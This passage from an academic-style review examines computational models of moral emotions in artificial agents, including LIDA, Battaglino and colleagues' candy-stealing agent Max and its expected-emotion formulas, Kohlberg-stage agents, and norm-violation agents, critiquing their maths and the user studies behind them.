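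*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test of whether language models notice moral features. The test changes details of a situation that should not matter morally and checks whether the model still picks out the same moral features. It does not use one language model to grade another, because the grader would need the ability being tested. An agent can give stable answers and still miss a whole class of wrongs. Max would do well on this test because he ignores everything his conditions leave out, but he would also miss his own trick on Mary every time.

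### Feelings that compete for attention

Feelings play a role earlier in LIDA, a general model of human cognition. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) describes how LIDA could handle moral choices. LIDA follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain compete for attention and that the winner's information becomes available to all the others.

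A LIDA agent goes through a cycle of sensing, attending and acting five to ten times a second. In each cycle it recognises what is around it, recalls related events, and builds a picture of its situation, which may contain more than it can consider at once. Small programs called attention codelets each put forward part of the picture, and the agent attends to the part with the highest activation. The agent stores feelings as nodes in its memory, each with a positive or negative value. An active feeling raises the activation of whatever it is attached to, so feelings help determine what the agent notices.

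If Max worked this way, his hunger would draw his attention to the candy. But if he had once seen Mary cry after a friend tricked her, the idea of misleading her might revive that memory, and the unpleasant feeling attached to it could draw his attention to her. He could then notice a wrong that nobody had listed. He would miss it if he had no such memory, or if his hunger were strong enough to keep his attention on the candy.

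Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who has learned to use Photoshop at work and feels an urge to copy it onto a home computer. One codelet proposes copying it. The employee associates copying with stealing, so the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal", and another codelet raises an objection. Each proposal starts a timer, each objection stops it, and the employee acts once a proposal has gone unopposed for long enough. If the employee applies the rule often, LIDA can form a new node, "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", with links to negative feelings. The node then becomes part of how the employee perceives such situations and prevents the proposal from arising. The employee therefore first detects the moral issue through an association between two ideas, and feelings take part only after practice.

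Wallach and colleagues describe LIDA as morally neutral. The agent may come to associate negative feelings with people outside its own group, for example, and would then notice strangers' faults more readily than harm done to them. LIDA's designers had built only parts of the model and had not yet designed attention codelets sensitive to morally relevant information, such as distress in a face or voice, or a way for the agent to learn what to attend to. Without these, the theory explains how feelings could bring a moral question to the agent's attention but gives no evidence that they would bring the right questions.

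### Learning from other people's reactions

*Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes that robots learn moral emotions from the people around them. In its main example, a robot sees one person hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot recognises the distress from the voice, face or posture and lowers the value it assigns to hitting, much as it would if it had hit someone itself and been scolded. After enough of these experiences, it should respond to a raised fist with something like alarm.

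They build the robot's emotions from four quantities: hope and fear, which are expectations of something good or bad, and relief and frustration, which follow when the expected thing does not happen. The overall value of an emotional state is then

*V* = hope + relief − fear − frustration

The value of the robot's state after an event is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. If it expected a scolding worth −3 and nobody scolded it, the value is 0 − (−3) = 3, which is relief. In this account, shame is the expectation of social punishment, and pride is the expectation of praise. Balkenius and colleagues also say that unexpectedly high praise can turn into embarrassment, but the formula would assign that state a positive value.

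The robot must also work out who caused the harm. Balkenius and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched simple objects cause harm and chose which of two actions was more severe. A model that used only physical features, such as force and distance travelled, predicted 80% of the choices. This suggests that a machine could detect some wrongs from movement alone, without being given words like "steal" or "hit".

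The robot would do worse with Max's trick. Mary does not know that he has misled her, so she shows no distress and may even thank him for the warning. A robot that learned from her reaction would conclude that misleading people is good. It could also raise false alarms. For example, it might assign a low value to vaccination after watching a nurse vaccinate a crying child. Balkenius and colleagues expect a robot to learn some distinctions of this kind, such as that between a playful punch and a malicious one, but they present an outline and report no experiments.

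The paper discusses further limits. A robot that sees someone being hit might lower its opinion of the victim as well as the attacker. It would struggle to learn that a community finds it terrible to fly a flag upside down, because the offence depends on what the flag means. It would also pick up the morals of the people it grew up among, good or bad. In a classic experiment the paper describes, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves.

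### Whether emotions reveal value

Philosophers who hold the perceptual theory of emotion offer a reason to use emotions in helping an artificial agent notice that something moral is at stake. They hold that emotions reveal value much as sight reveals colours and shapes. On this view, someone who is indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler experiences the punishment as unjust, and this experience can justify the belief that it is unjust. Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring defend versions of the theory. Stark's claim that moral perception needs emotion is stronger, although in the sentence that Battaglino and colleagues quote, Stark writes only that this "has been argued".

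Milona and Naar, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, examine the objection that emotions, unlike perceptions, always depend on some earlier mental state. Nobody can fear a dog without first seeing it, hearing it or believing that it is there. They reply that the earlier state need not include a judgement of value. A person can see a bear and fear it before having any thought about reasons to avoid it. *Emotion-enriched moral perception* (2024) similarly argues that a justified emotion requires only some non-moral information and a fitting response to it, so moral justification can start with emotions.

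Ralph Wedgwood raised a harder problem. Suppose a mother arrives at school, sees other children mocking and pushing her son, and becomes angry. What she sees and her tendency to get angry at such things seem to explain her anger completely. The wrongness of the bullying is not part of that explanation, whereas a jar's roundness helps explain why it looks round.

Milona and Naar reply that the same reasoning would exclude a jar from the explanation of why someone sees it as round. Light from the jar reaches the eye in one pattern when a person looks from above and in another from an angle, and the visual system turns both into an experience of roundness. The light and the visual system could explain that experience, but the jar still matters because it would not have looked round if it were not round. Similarly, the mother would also have been angry if the children had taunted her son for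 being tall. Many different events would make her angry, perhaps because each gives her a reason to step in. The reply works only if her tendency to get angry matches the real wrongs fairly well. If she also got angry whenever other children beat her son at chess, her anger would be poor evidence of bullying.

Emotions also differ from perceptions in how well they serve as reasons for belief. Critics such as Michael Brady point out that "I saw it" is a good answer to someone who doubts that an event happened, but "I was angry" is a poor answer to someone who doubts that it was wrong (discussed in Kauppinen 2024, *How Emotions Grasp Value*). People expect the angry person to say what there was to be angry about. Milona and Naar themselves give a lower standing to emotions that depend on hearsay. If Mary tells Max about a theft and he gets angry, his anger does not directly justify a moral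 belief, and he has to infer that the act was wrong from his anger and what she told him.

Kauppinen proposes that emotion helps us grasp value but does not justify our beliefs about it. He uses an episode from *Les Misérables* in which Jean Valjean steals a coin from an orphan. In Kauppinen's telling, Jean knows at once that the theft is wrong but ignores this. He fully grasps what he has done only later, when he weeps with guilt and shame. If this case is believable, Stark's claim is too strong, because Jean noticed the wrong before he felt anything. Emotion then made the wrong harder for him to ignore.

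### Whether the belief or the emotion does the detecting

Max, the agent designed by Battaglino and colleagues, uses a belief to detect that a value is at stake. If a programmer removed all its emotions, Max would still add honesty to its list of values at stake and adopt the goal of re-establishing it. Max would lose only the emotional scoring of its plans and its emotional reactions afterwards. The design therefore does not support Stark's claim.

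Defenders of emotional perception can reply that this is true only of appraisals with listed conditions, and that an agent can also learn its appraisals. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, distinguishes valuing an action itself, based on past experience, from working out its value using a model of what it would cause. A robot that had learned from experience to treat hitting as bad could react to a raised fist before it believed that anyone was violating a value. If a programmer removed the learned reaction, the robot would no longer notice that something moral was at stake. The same holds for the employee in LIDA once avoiding unlicensed copying has become a habit.

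Sceptics may object that this is only pattern recognition, since a spam filter also learns from examples to identify bad things without feeling reproach. Whether a learned reaction counts as a functional emotion depends on what else it does. In LIDA, it changes what the agent attends to and remembers, which comes close to the reorganised processing that Goldenberg and Gross require. In the simplest version of the robot, it lowers one number in a table. Either way, the reply shows only that an emotion could detect that something moral is at stake. A list of conditions would still detect an ordinary theft, and a classifier with no emotional role might detect the trick on Mary.

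Learned detectors make mistakes of their own. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that large language models often overreact to particular wordings but barely change their judgements in situations where people's shift substantially. The emotion representations in language models that activate on dangerous or harmful requests could have the same weakness, responding to the word "steal" but not to a theft described in neutral terms.

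The philosopher Hutton argues that people with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs if they learn to notice warning signs, such as uneasiness about their own anger or the reactions of others. A designer could apply this to an agent by using its learned reactions to detect that something moral may be at stake, and requiring a further check before it acts. Max would still be alarmed when he saw a man take the old lady's necklace, but he would look at her face before grabbing the man, who is her son.

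## Choosing the plan with the best expected emotions

Max notices that stealing the candy would violate honesty, but to decide whether to steal it, he also has to consider how much he wants it and how likely Mary is to say yes. In the model by Battaglino and colleagues, he predicts four emotions for each plan and subtracts the negative ones from the positive ones to get the plan's expected emotional reward. He then carries out the plan with the highest expected reward.

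### The formulas

Max first works out what a plan would probably do. Each action has a list of possible effects with their probabilities, and planning software combines these into *P*, the probability that the plan reaches its goal. The plan also has an effort, *E*, which in the simplest case is the number of actions in it. Each of Max's ordinary goals has an importance, and each value has a weight of *r* + *d*, its importance to Max plus the degree to which his society shares it. The four anticipated emotions are then:

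- joy = *P* × (total importance of the goals the plan achieves) / *E*
- distress = *P* × (total importance of the other goals the plan makes unachievable) / *E*
- pride = *P* × (total weight of the values the plan restores) / *E*
- self-reproach = *P* × (total weight of the values the plan violates) / *E*

The plan's score is

*u* = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

Joy and distress concern what Max wants for himself. If stealing the candy would also make him miss dinner with Mary, he predicts distress. He can predict pride only when a value is already at stake and his plan would restore it, as when he stops a robber.

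Battaglino and colleagues adapted these formulas from an expected-utility model of emotion, in which an emotion is stronger when the outcome is more probable and matters more. They added effort and the moral emotions. They took the original model from Gratch, Marsella and colleagues, whose 2009 study *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* compared several computational models with people's emotional reactions and found that some predicted these clearly better than others.

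The agent chooses its plan with a simple loop:

1. It starts with no best plan and sets the best score to the lowest possible value.
2. It takes each of its goals in turn, and each plan for that goal, and calculates *u*.
3. Whenever a plan scores higher than the best so far, it stores that plan and its score.
4. When it has tried every plan, it adopts the stored plan and the goal that the plan serves.

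The agent therefore chooses its goal and its plan together.

### Max's choice in numbers

Battaglino and colleagues describe the candy example without numbers, so the numbers here are illustrative. The candy has an importance of 0.8, and both plans take an effort of 1. Stealing works 90% of the time and asking works 40% of the time. Max cares a good deal about honesty, so its weight is 1.1.

| | Steal, honesty 1.1 | Steal, honesty 0.2 | Ask |
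|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Joy | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Self-reproach | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Score | −0.27 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

Max asks, although he will probably get no candy. If honesty had a weight of only 0.2, he would steal.

He switches where the two plans score the same. If *w* is the weight of honesty, that happens when 0.9 × (0.8 − *w*) = 0.32, so *w* is about 0.44. More generally, when the two plans take equal effort and stealing is the likelier to succeed, the switch comes at

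*w* = importance of the candy × (1 − *P* of asking / *P* of stealing)

Whether Max steals therefore depends on Mary as well as on his own values. A weight of 0.09 is enough to keep him from stealing if she says yes 80% of the time, but he needs a weight of 0.71 if she says yes only 10% of the time. This is believable in a character, since people find it easier to be honest when they lose little by it.

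### What the formulas imply

All four emotions contain the same factor, *P*/*E*, so the score can also be written as

*u* = (*P*/*E*) × (goals achieved + values restored − goals blocked − values violated)

The factor makes sense for a plan that does more good than harm, because a better chance of success raises the plan's score and more effort lowers it. Both effects are reversed for a plan that does more harm than good.

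If Max had a 10% chance of getting away with the candy instead of 90%, he would predict self-reproach of 0.11 instead of 0.99. The score for stealing would rise from −0.27 to −0.03, so he would prefer a theft that was likely to fail over one that was likely to succeed. Battaglino and colleagues could reply that Max has not violated honesty if he never gets hold of the candy, but many people would feel guilty about a serious attempt. *P* is also the wrong probability to use, because it measures his chance of reaching his goal, not his chance of stealing. If Max is sure to snatch the candy but will probably drop it in the mud, his chance of eating it may be only 20%. The formula would then multiply his self-reproach by 0.2, even though he is certain to steal the candy.

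Effort causes a similar problem. A theft that takes an effort of 3 scores −0.09, which is better than the −0.27 for an easy one. Most people would, if anything, judge the more laborious theft more harshly, because the thief had more time to reconsider. A designer could avoid this by subtracting effort from the score, so that extra work always lowered a plan's score.

Once the agent has acted, the model treats effort in the opposite way, multiplying joy, distress, pride and self-reproach by it. For the laborious theft, Max predicts self-reproach of 0.9 × 1.1 / 3 = 0.33. Afterwards, the rule adds the importance of a goal to the weight of the value and multiplies the sum by 3, which gives at least 3.3. His joy at eating the candy is predicted to be 0.24 but comes to 2.4. Each rule is reasonable by itself, since a planner should dislike wasted effort and people do care more about things they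 have worked for. But anticipated emotions are supposed to forecast what the agent will feel, and these forecasts are too low by a factor of at least ten.

Max also fails to anticipate disappointment. If Mary refuses, he will be distressed afterwards, but the formula for distress counts only the other goals that a plan blocks, so a possible refusal does not lower the score for asking. If he counted that distress at the full importance of the candy, asking would score 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.16. Honesty would then need a weight of 0.89 to stop him from stealing, twice the earlier weight.

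A plan's expected joy can outweigh any violation if it is large enough. Even with a weight of 1.1 for honesty, Max steals once the candy's importance exceeds 1.98. The weight of honesty cannot exceed 2, because *r* and *d* are each at most 1, but joy adds up over all the goals a plan achieves. If the money in Mary's purse would buy Max a candy, an ice cream and a cinema ticket, each with an importance of 0.8, stealing the purse scores 0.9 × (2.4 − 1.1) = 1.17, far more than asking for the candy. The formula counts honesty once however much he takes, so it predicts the same self-reproach for stealing a candy as for stealing a house. A designer who wanted to rule out certain acts would have to remove those plans before the agent scored them.

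Because *r* and *d* are added, a Max who cares deeply about honesty (*r* = 1) in a society that hardly does (*d* = 0.1) makes the same choices as a Max who hardly cares in a society that cares deeply. Either number can be negative. If Max gives honesty an importance of 0.5 and lives among people who despise it (*d* = −0.8), its weight is −0.3. His predicted self-reproach is then negative, which raises the score for stealing to 0.99, so he would be more willing to steal than someone with no values, even though he believes in honesty.

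The agent predicts no self-reproach for doing nothing about somebody else's wrong. Max sees the robber take the old lady's necklace. If restraining the robber has an even chance of success, the predicted pride is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Buying an ice cream, with an importance of 0.8, is almost sure to succeed and scores 0.76, so Max does that instead. He predicts no self-reproach for leaving her because the robber, not Max, violated honesty.

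The agent cannot choose to do nothing unless a programmer lists that as a plan, because the loop starts from the lowest possible score and always returns a plan if there is one. Battaglino and colleagues write that Max will drop his goal if honesty matters more to him than chocolate, but if he had no other goals and stealing were his only plan, he would steal even though that plan scores −0.27. Adding a "leave it" plan with a score of zero would fix this. It would also stop him from choosing between thefts based on which is more likely to fail.

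### Dilemmas and Iphigenia

Max's choice is fairly easy, since asking violates nothing. Battaglino and Damiano (2012), in *Emotional appraisal of moral dilemma in characters*, had earlier modelled a much harder choice from Euripides' play *Iphigenia in Aulis*. The Greek fleet cannot sail for Troy because there is no wind, and a seer tells its leader, Agamemnon, that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to appease the goddess Artemis. In the model, Agamemnon values his country at 0.8 and his daughter's life at 0.9.

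Sacrificing Iphigenia would restore the value of country and violate the value of her life, and saving her would do the reverse. Battaglino and Damiano call this crossed pattern a chiasmus, and their agent recognises a dilemma by looking for it. They use an older pair of formulas, with shame in place of self-reproach:

- pride = *r* × number of steps × *P*
- shame = *r* × (1 − *l*) × number of steps × *P*

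Here *l* is the probability that the agent can restore the violated value later. In a dilemma it is 0, because carrying out one plan rules out the other. Each plan has two steps and a success probability of 0.5, so these factors cancel. Sacrificing Iphigenia scores 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and saving her scores 0.1. If Agamemnon considered only his own values, he would save her.

Agamemnon then adds to each value's weight for every person or group that shares it. The amount added is the value's priority multiplied by the strength of his relationship with them. His brother Menelaus (strength 1), Ulysses (0.5) and the fleet (0.3) all care about the country, which adds 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.24 and brings its weight to 2.24. Sacrificing Iphigenia now scores 2.24 − 0.9 = 1.34 and saving her scores −1.34, so he writes to summon her. The result depends on whom the designers include. They list nobody who shares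 his concern for Iphigenia's life, though her mother does in the play.

In the play, Agamemnon then regrets the letter and writes another telling her not to come. To reproduce this, Battaglino and Damiano remove the shared values from his beliefs. They also raise the success probability of the sacrifice to 0.9, because Iphigenia is now on her way. Sacrificing her now scores 2 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.18, while saving her still scores 0.1. He changes his mind only because the shared values were removed. With them, the sacrifice would have scored 2.41 and he would have gone through with it. Battaglino and Damiano took that removal from the plot, so the example does not show that the agent's emotions can produce a change of heart.

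The example does show an advantage of calculating the emotions separately, since Agamemnon's shame would not be visible from the final score alone. When he decides on the sacrifice, the agent has values of 2.24 for pride and 0.9 for shame, and a storyteller can use both to portray him as torn.

A later paper, *A Character Model with Moral Emotions* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2014), says that a character is in a dilemma if its plans have the same expected emotional reward. A tie is a poor test for a dilemma. Max's two plans tie when honesty has a weight of 0.44, but he can still ask for the candy without violating anything. Agamemnon's plans never tie, yet he has to betray either his country or his daughter. The crossed pattern is a better test because it depends on what each plan would violate, not on how close the scores are.

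If two plans tie, the agent with four emotions keeps whichever it examined first. Battaglino (2013) acknowledges in *Agents with a Moral Dimension* that this version does not detect dilemmas explicitly, and lists adding a check as future work. The check would add substantial computation, because the agent would have to compare its plans with one another as well as score each one. Without it, the agent has no more reason to pause or ask a person for advice when it is about to sacrifice someone's life than when it is making a trivial choice.

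### Putting the model into characters

Battaglino, Damiano and Dias (2014), in *Telling the Difference Between Asking and Stealing*, built the model into FAtiMA, an existing program for creating emotional characters. They left out *d* and gave each goal separate importance values for success and failure, so that a character can mind losing something more than it would enjoy getting it. They then ran a version of the candy story in which Boo and Charlie are both hungry, and Mary has a candy that she wants to give to her friend Tom. Honesty has a high priority for Boo and a very low one for Charlie.

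Boo asks for the candy, Mary refuses, and Boo feels distress. Charlie steals it and feels strong joy with very little shame. Mary, who can no longer give Tom the candy, gets angry and yells at Charlie. The run confirms that the formulas work in a program and that the same rules can produce both an honest and a dishonest character. It is not evidence that the formulas match human psychology, because a programmer sets the priorities and can adjust them until each character behaves as the story requires.

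Battaglino and Damiano (2015), in *Coping with Moral Emotions*, propose rules for how a character responds to a bad feeling. If it feels shame, it lowers the priority of the value it has violated and carries on with its plan. If it feels remorse, because one of its goals has also failed, it tries to restore both the value and the goal. So if Charlie steals the candy and enjoys it, he comes to care less about honesty, and stealing will score higher the next time. If the theft also makes him lose something he wanted, he tries to make amends. Some people do behave like this, and it might make a good story, but it would be a serious fault in an agent meant to keep its values, since each successful violation would make another more likely. Battaglino and Damiano had not implemented these rules, and they warn that a designer would have to balance such changes against the need for stable behaviour.

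### Comparing the model with people's choices

*A Character Model with Moral Emotions* also reports the main test of the model. Battaglino and Damiano recruited 42 Italians aged 23 to 65 and presented the test as an online acting exercise. The participants read three short stories, each with a picture showing the ranking of the main character's values. They put themselves in the character's place, chose one of two actions, and picked the emotions that would accompany that action.

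In one story, Charlie wants a rose for his girlfriend and asks his cousin Wallace for the key to their uncle's nursery, which the uncle lets nobody enter. In another, Pier has spread lies about Tom and taken his place as director of the school newspaper. Tom finds proof that Pier cheated on a test and can use it to humiliate him. In the last, Mark receives an offer for his dream job as a judge in New York just after his wife accepted hers in Rome.

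| Character | Priorities in the model | Model's choice | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Loyalty to Charlie 8.5, honesty 7.0 | Give Charlie the key | 69% |
| Tom | Justice 8.5, pity 7.5 | Humiliate Pier | About 82% |
| Mark | Happiness 8.5, family 8.0 | Stay in New York | Nearly all |

In the simplest case, Wallace gives Charlie the key because doing so violates honesty and scores −7.0, while refusing violates loyalty and scores −8.5. Tom predicts pride at restoring justice and joy at getting his position back, which together outweigh his shame at being pitiless. Battaglino and Damiano call the model's choices "right", meaning only that they match what the character did in the play or dramatic situation behind each story.

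Overall, about 81% of participants chose the model's action. Their own values made little difference. In Wallace's story, 69% of those who ranked honesty and loyalty as he did chose the model's action, compared with 64% of those who ranked them the other way. Participants seem to have reasoned from the character's values, as instructed, so the test is a good measure of what an audience expects from a character but a much weaker measure of how people make their own moral choices.

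The 81% probably overstates how well the model predicts even that. Everyone read the stories in the same order, and after each one they saw the model's answer and a score for how closely they had matched it. Agreement rose with each story. Battaglino and Damiano acknowledge that participants may have been learning how the game worked, and recommend a random order for future tests. Only Wallace's story came before any feedback, and 29 of the 42 participants agreed with the model on it. Although this is only one story, the result is better than guessing, which would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

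The much simpler rule of choosing the action that serves the character's higher-ranked value would have done equally well, because the model chooses that action in all three stories. Participants had just seen a picture of the ranking, so anyone who followed it would have agreed with the model every time without predicting any emotions.

The test also left out most of what distinguishes the formulas. Battaglino and Damiano assumed that every plan would succeed and consisted of one action, so *P* and *E* were both 1. Nobody had to choose between a dishonest plan that would probably work and an honest one that might fail, as Max does. The odd effects of dividing by effort, or of multiplying self-reproach by the chance of success, could not appear either. No story set a selfish desire against a value alone. Tom's revenge also served justice, which already outranked pity, and Mark's ambition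 and happiness supported the same choice. The test therefore doesn't show whether enough joy outweighs a violation, or how much would be enough.

The results for emotions were weaker than those for actions. For Wallace, the model predicted only shame, and 47% of participants chose it. Another 26% chose pride, and those who refused Charlie the key were especially likely to choose it. Some said they were proud of having been loyal or having acted rightly. The model cannot account for this pride because it allows pride only for restoring a value already at stake, whereas these participants were proud of keeping a value safe.

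This omission affects choices as well as feelings. If Max could predict pride at getting the candy without stealing, asking would score 0.4 × (0.8 + *w*) under the model's formula. He would then resist theft once his honesty weight, *w*, reached about 0.31 instead of 0.44. Battaglino and Damiano accept that the model should distinguish restoring a value from protecting one. They also found that 23% of participants chose remorse for Wallace, often because he had done something wrong, although the model also requires a failed goal.

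*Narrative Scenarios as a Testbed for Moral Agents* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2014) reports a separate experiment in which 20 people rated the emotions assigned to characters in scenes from *Hamlet* and three French novels. Half saw the full set of emotions, including moral ones, and half saw only those that concern goals. In the scene where Ophelia lies to Hamlet, one group read that he felt anger, reproach and distress, while the other read only that he felt distress. Across all the scenes, people rated the full set as more complete and more believable, though the difference in believability was clear in only two of the four scenes. This is some support for including moral emotions when a program describes a character's feelings. The experiment did not test the choice of plan, because the characters had already acted.

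In *Modeling Emotion Understanding in Stories*, Ceccaldi, Battaglino and colleagues later gave the stories about Wallace, Tom and Mark to 13patients recovering from traumatic brain injuries, whose understanding of emotion was impaired, and to 11 healthy people. The patients chose the model's action in 2.15 of the three stories on average, and the healthy participants in 2.00. The groups did not differ significantly in the actions or the emotions they chose, although the patients tended to select more emotions, both those the model predicted and those it did not. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The comparison was also uneven, because an experimenter helped the patients while the healthy participants worked alone at home.

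One patient chose the same action as the model in two of the three stories but identified only three of nine emotions. She said she could understand emotions only when they were "black or white". *An Emotional Agent for Moral Impairment Rehabilitation in TBI Patients* (Ceccaldi, Damiano and colleagues, 2020) suggests that choosing the action depends more on reasoning than on emotional skill. If so, people can choose the same action for Wallace as the model without having predicted how he would feel.

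## Other rules for anticipated emotions, and what emotion adds to values

The brain-injury patient mostly chose as the model did but misread the emotions, which raises the doubt that predicting Max's feelings may add nothing if his goals and values are enough to determine what he does. Whether the predictions add anything could depend on how an agent uses them. Max's model adds up joy and self-reproach, but other designers have ranked the emotions or also counted other people's reactions.

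### Ranking emotions by moral stage

In the additive model, enough joy can outweigh any amount of shame. Shaheed and Cunningham (2008), in *Agents making moral decisions*, built an agent without this property. They started from the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who gave people of different ages moral dilemmas and sorted their reasoning into six stages. Shaheed and Cunningham modelled three of the stages and matched each to a pair of emotions.

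| Stage | What matters to the person | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Their own interests | Joy, distress |
| 3 | Other people's approval | Being admired, being reproached |
| 4 | Laws and social rules, for their own sake | Pride, shame |

An agent at a higher stage still has the emotions of the lower ones. To choose between two plans, it compares the emotional states they lead to, A and B, and ignores any emotion that appears in both. It prefers A if either of these holds:

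- A contains a good emotion that ranks higher than every emotion found only in B.
- B contains a bad emotion that ranks higher than every emotion found only in A.

Taken literally, this rule can contradict itself. Suppose a stage-4 Max compares stealing the candy, which brings joy and shame, with leaving it, which brings neither. No emotion is found only in leaving the candy, so joy outranks all such emotions by default and Max prefers to steal. Shame also outranks them by default, so he prefers to leave the candy too. When one plan brings pride and the other shame, the rule gives Max no preference, because the two emotions rank equally and neither condition holds.

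Shaheed and Cunningham say that the highest stage of reasoning should count most. The agent makes the choice they intended in both cases if it finds the highest stage at which the two states differ and decides by the emotions of that stage alone. Max then leaves the candy however much he wants it, even if taking it would also get him an ice cream and a cinema ticket. The drawback is that the faintest shame outweighs any amount of distress, so he would go hungry for a week to avoid telling a trivial lie.

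They ran the agent on two children's stories. In *The Three Little Pigs*, they specified that any house brings joy and that building with brick is hard work, which brings distress. Stage-4 pigs feel pride at building with brick and shame at building with anything else. Pigs at stage 3 or above admire those who build with brick and reproach those who do not. Stage-2 pigs always built with straw or sticks, and stage-4 pigs always built with brick. A stage-3 pig built with brick only if it believed another pig was around who would judge it.

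These results follow from rules that Shaheed and Cunningham wrote by hand, and those rules don't involve the wolf. Shaheed and Cunningham point out that other rules would also fit the story. For example, if a brick house made pigs feel safe, a sensible stage-2 pig might build one out of fear and hope.

The other story was *The Pied Piper of Hamelin*, in which villagers promise to pay a piper for getting rid of their rats, break the promise, and lose their children to him. Shaheed and Cunningham varied the piper's stage and the stage he attributed to the villagers, who were in fact at stage 4.

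| Piper's stage | Stage he attributes to the villagers | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | They agree, and the villagers pay |
| 2 | 4 | They agree, and the villagers pay |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | They agree and the villagers pay, but only if he is able to take the children |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | No agreement |

None of the settings reproduced the story. The agents appraise every step of a plan before they start, so the villagers cannot make a promise in good faith and then change their minds when payment is due. They also assume that everyone knows their true stage, so they cannot hope to fool the piper with a false promise. The design therefore leaves out temptation and deceit, two common reasons people do wrong.

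### Self-image and social image

Taverner, Cordova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes*, designed a BDI agent that decides whether to break a norm. The agent scores complying and violating separately, using the same formula for each:

score = *w*₁ × self-image + *w*₂ × social image + *w*₃ × utility

Self-image stands for the pride or guilt the agent expects to feel, social image for the gratitude or disgust it expects from others, and utility for the practical benefit. The weights represent how much the agent cares about each. The agent complies if complying scores at least as high as violating.

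The agent's mood runs from −1 (guilt) through 0 (calm) to 1 (pride), and it has separate tendencies to feel pride and guilt. Self-image is then

- for complying: (mood + pride tendency)²
- for violating: 1 − (mood + guilt tendency)²

For social image, the agent averages the gratitude or disgust that others have shown toward its past actions and divides by the number of other agents.

In the worked example, two drivers consider breaking a 60 km/h speed limit. AgentA is prone to both pride and guilt, with weights of 0.75, 0.9 and 0.5. AgentB is prone to pride but hardly to guilt, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5.

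| | AgentA complies | AgentA speeds | AgentB complies | AgentB speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image | 2.25 | −1.25 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| Social image | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Utility | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Score | 2.11 | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

AgentA keeps to the speed limit and AgentB exceeds it. Taverner and colleagues describe the drivers as calm, which means a mood of 0, but use 0.5 in their calculations. Using the correct figure doesn't change either driver's choice.

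A more serious mistake is that the formula adds other people's disgust to the score for violating. If AgentB cared ten times as much about its social image, its preference for speeding would grow from about 0.10 to 0.17. The designers presumably meant to subtract disgust, which would make an AgentB that cared this much about its image slow down. The model also predicts the same guilt for every norm, so an agent would feel no worse about an assault than about speeding. Taverner and colleagues list fixing this as future work and have not yet tested the model beyond the example.

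### The redundancy objection

Someone could accept all of these designs as ways to choose and still deny that the emotions contribute anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent calculates its anticipated emotions from its goals, values and beliefs by a fixed rule.
2. Those emotions affect its choice only through the score or ranking that the agent calculates from them.
3. So a program that did the same calculation, but called the results "value gained" and "value lost", would always make the same choice.
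4. If removing the emotions never changes a choice, they add nothing to the choosing that goals and values did not already supply.

The argument counts against the additive model, because Max's score for stealing is −0.27 whether the program subtracts "self-reproach" or "honesty lost". It also counts against Shaheed and Cunningham's ranking, since a pig could simply put its own rules above other pigs' approval, and their approval above its own comfort. Economists already write such models without emotions. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a common one, in which a person who does *c* when the norm calls for *c*\* incurs a "psychic cost" of γ(*c* − *c*\*)². This term could represent guilt or embarrassment, but the equation is the same either way.

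*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) makes a similar complaint about several agents that learn from rewards, arguing that their emotional appraisals amount to standard techniques under new names. For example, an "appraisal of novelty" is the usual bonus for trying something unfamiliar.

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, built a planner that has values but no emotions, which makes it a good comparison. It chooses meals for an elderly person in a robot's care. Each value has a target, *T*, and a current level of satisfaction, *S*, which falls over time if nothing serves the value. It also has a salience, which is how much it matters to the task. The importance of attending to a value is

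salience × (*T* − *S*)²

or zero if the value has already reached its target. The planner chooses the plan that makes the total as small as possible. Because of the square, one badly neglected value counts for more than several slightly neglected ones.

When desire, health, wealth and sustainability were equally important, the planner chose a frozen meal. It ordered pizza from a cheap multinational when wealth mattered somewhat more and sustainability did not matter, and it made toast when wealth mattered above everything else. Cranefield and colleagues also report that it chose a local pizza company in one case, but by their published numbers the frozen meal was the better choice, because it does better on all three of the values that were below target.

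This planner does some things that people might credit to emotion. For instance, the longer nobody brings the person coffee, the more urgent the need for it becomes. If honesty were among its values, the planner could also decide whether to take Mary's candy.

Defenders of emotional agents can reply that emotion does something goals and values cannot do alone. A difference in behaviour is not enough to show this, because a utility function can reproduce almost any pattern of choices if it can refer to enough of the agent's history and surroundings. A fair test would compare the emotional agent with an unemotional one that has the same information and computing time. In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz recommends defining an emotion by its role in the program, then comparing agents with and without it on one task in many environments. He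 had already used such a method in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions* (2004), where he found a benefit from "anger" in simulated foraging agents.

Many comparisons are less careful. In their survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), Moerland, Broekens and Jonker describe comparisons in which only the emotional agent had an estimate of its distance from the goal, so any advantage could have come from that estimate.

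### Sensitivity to an audience

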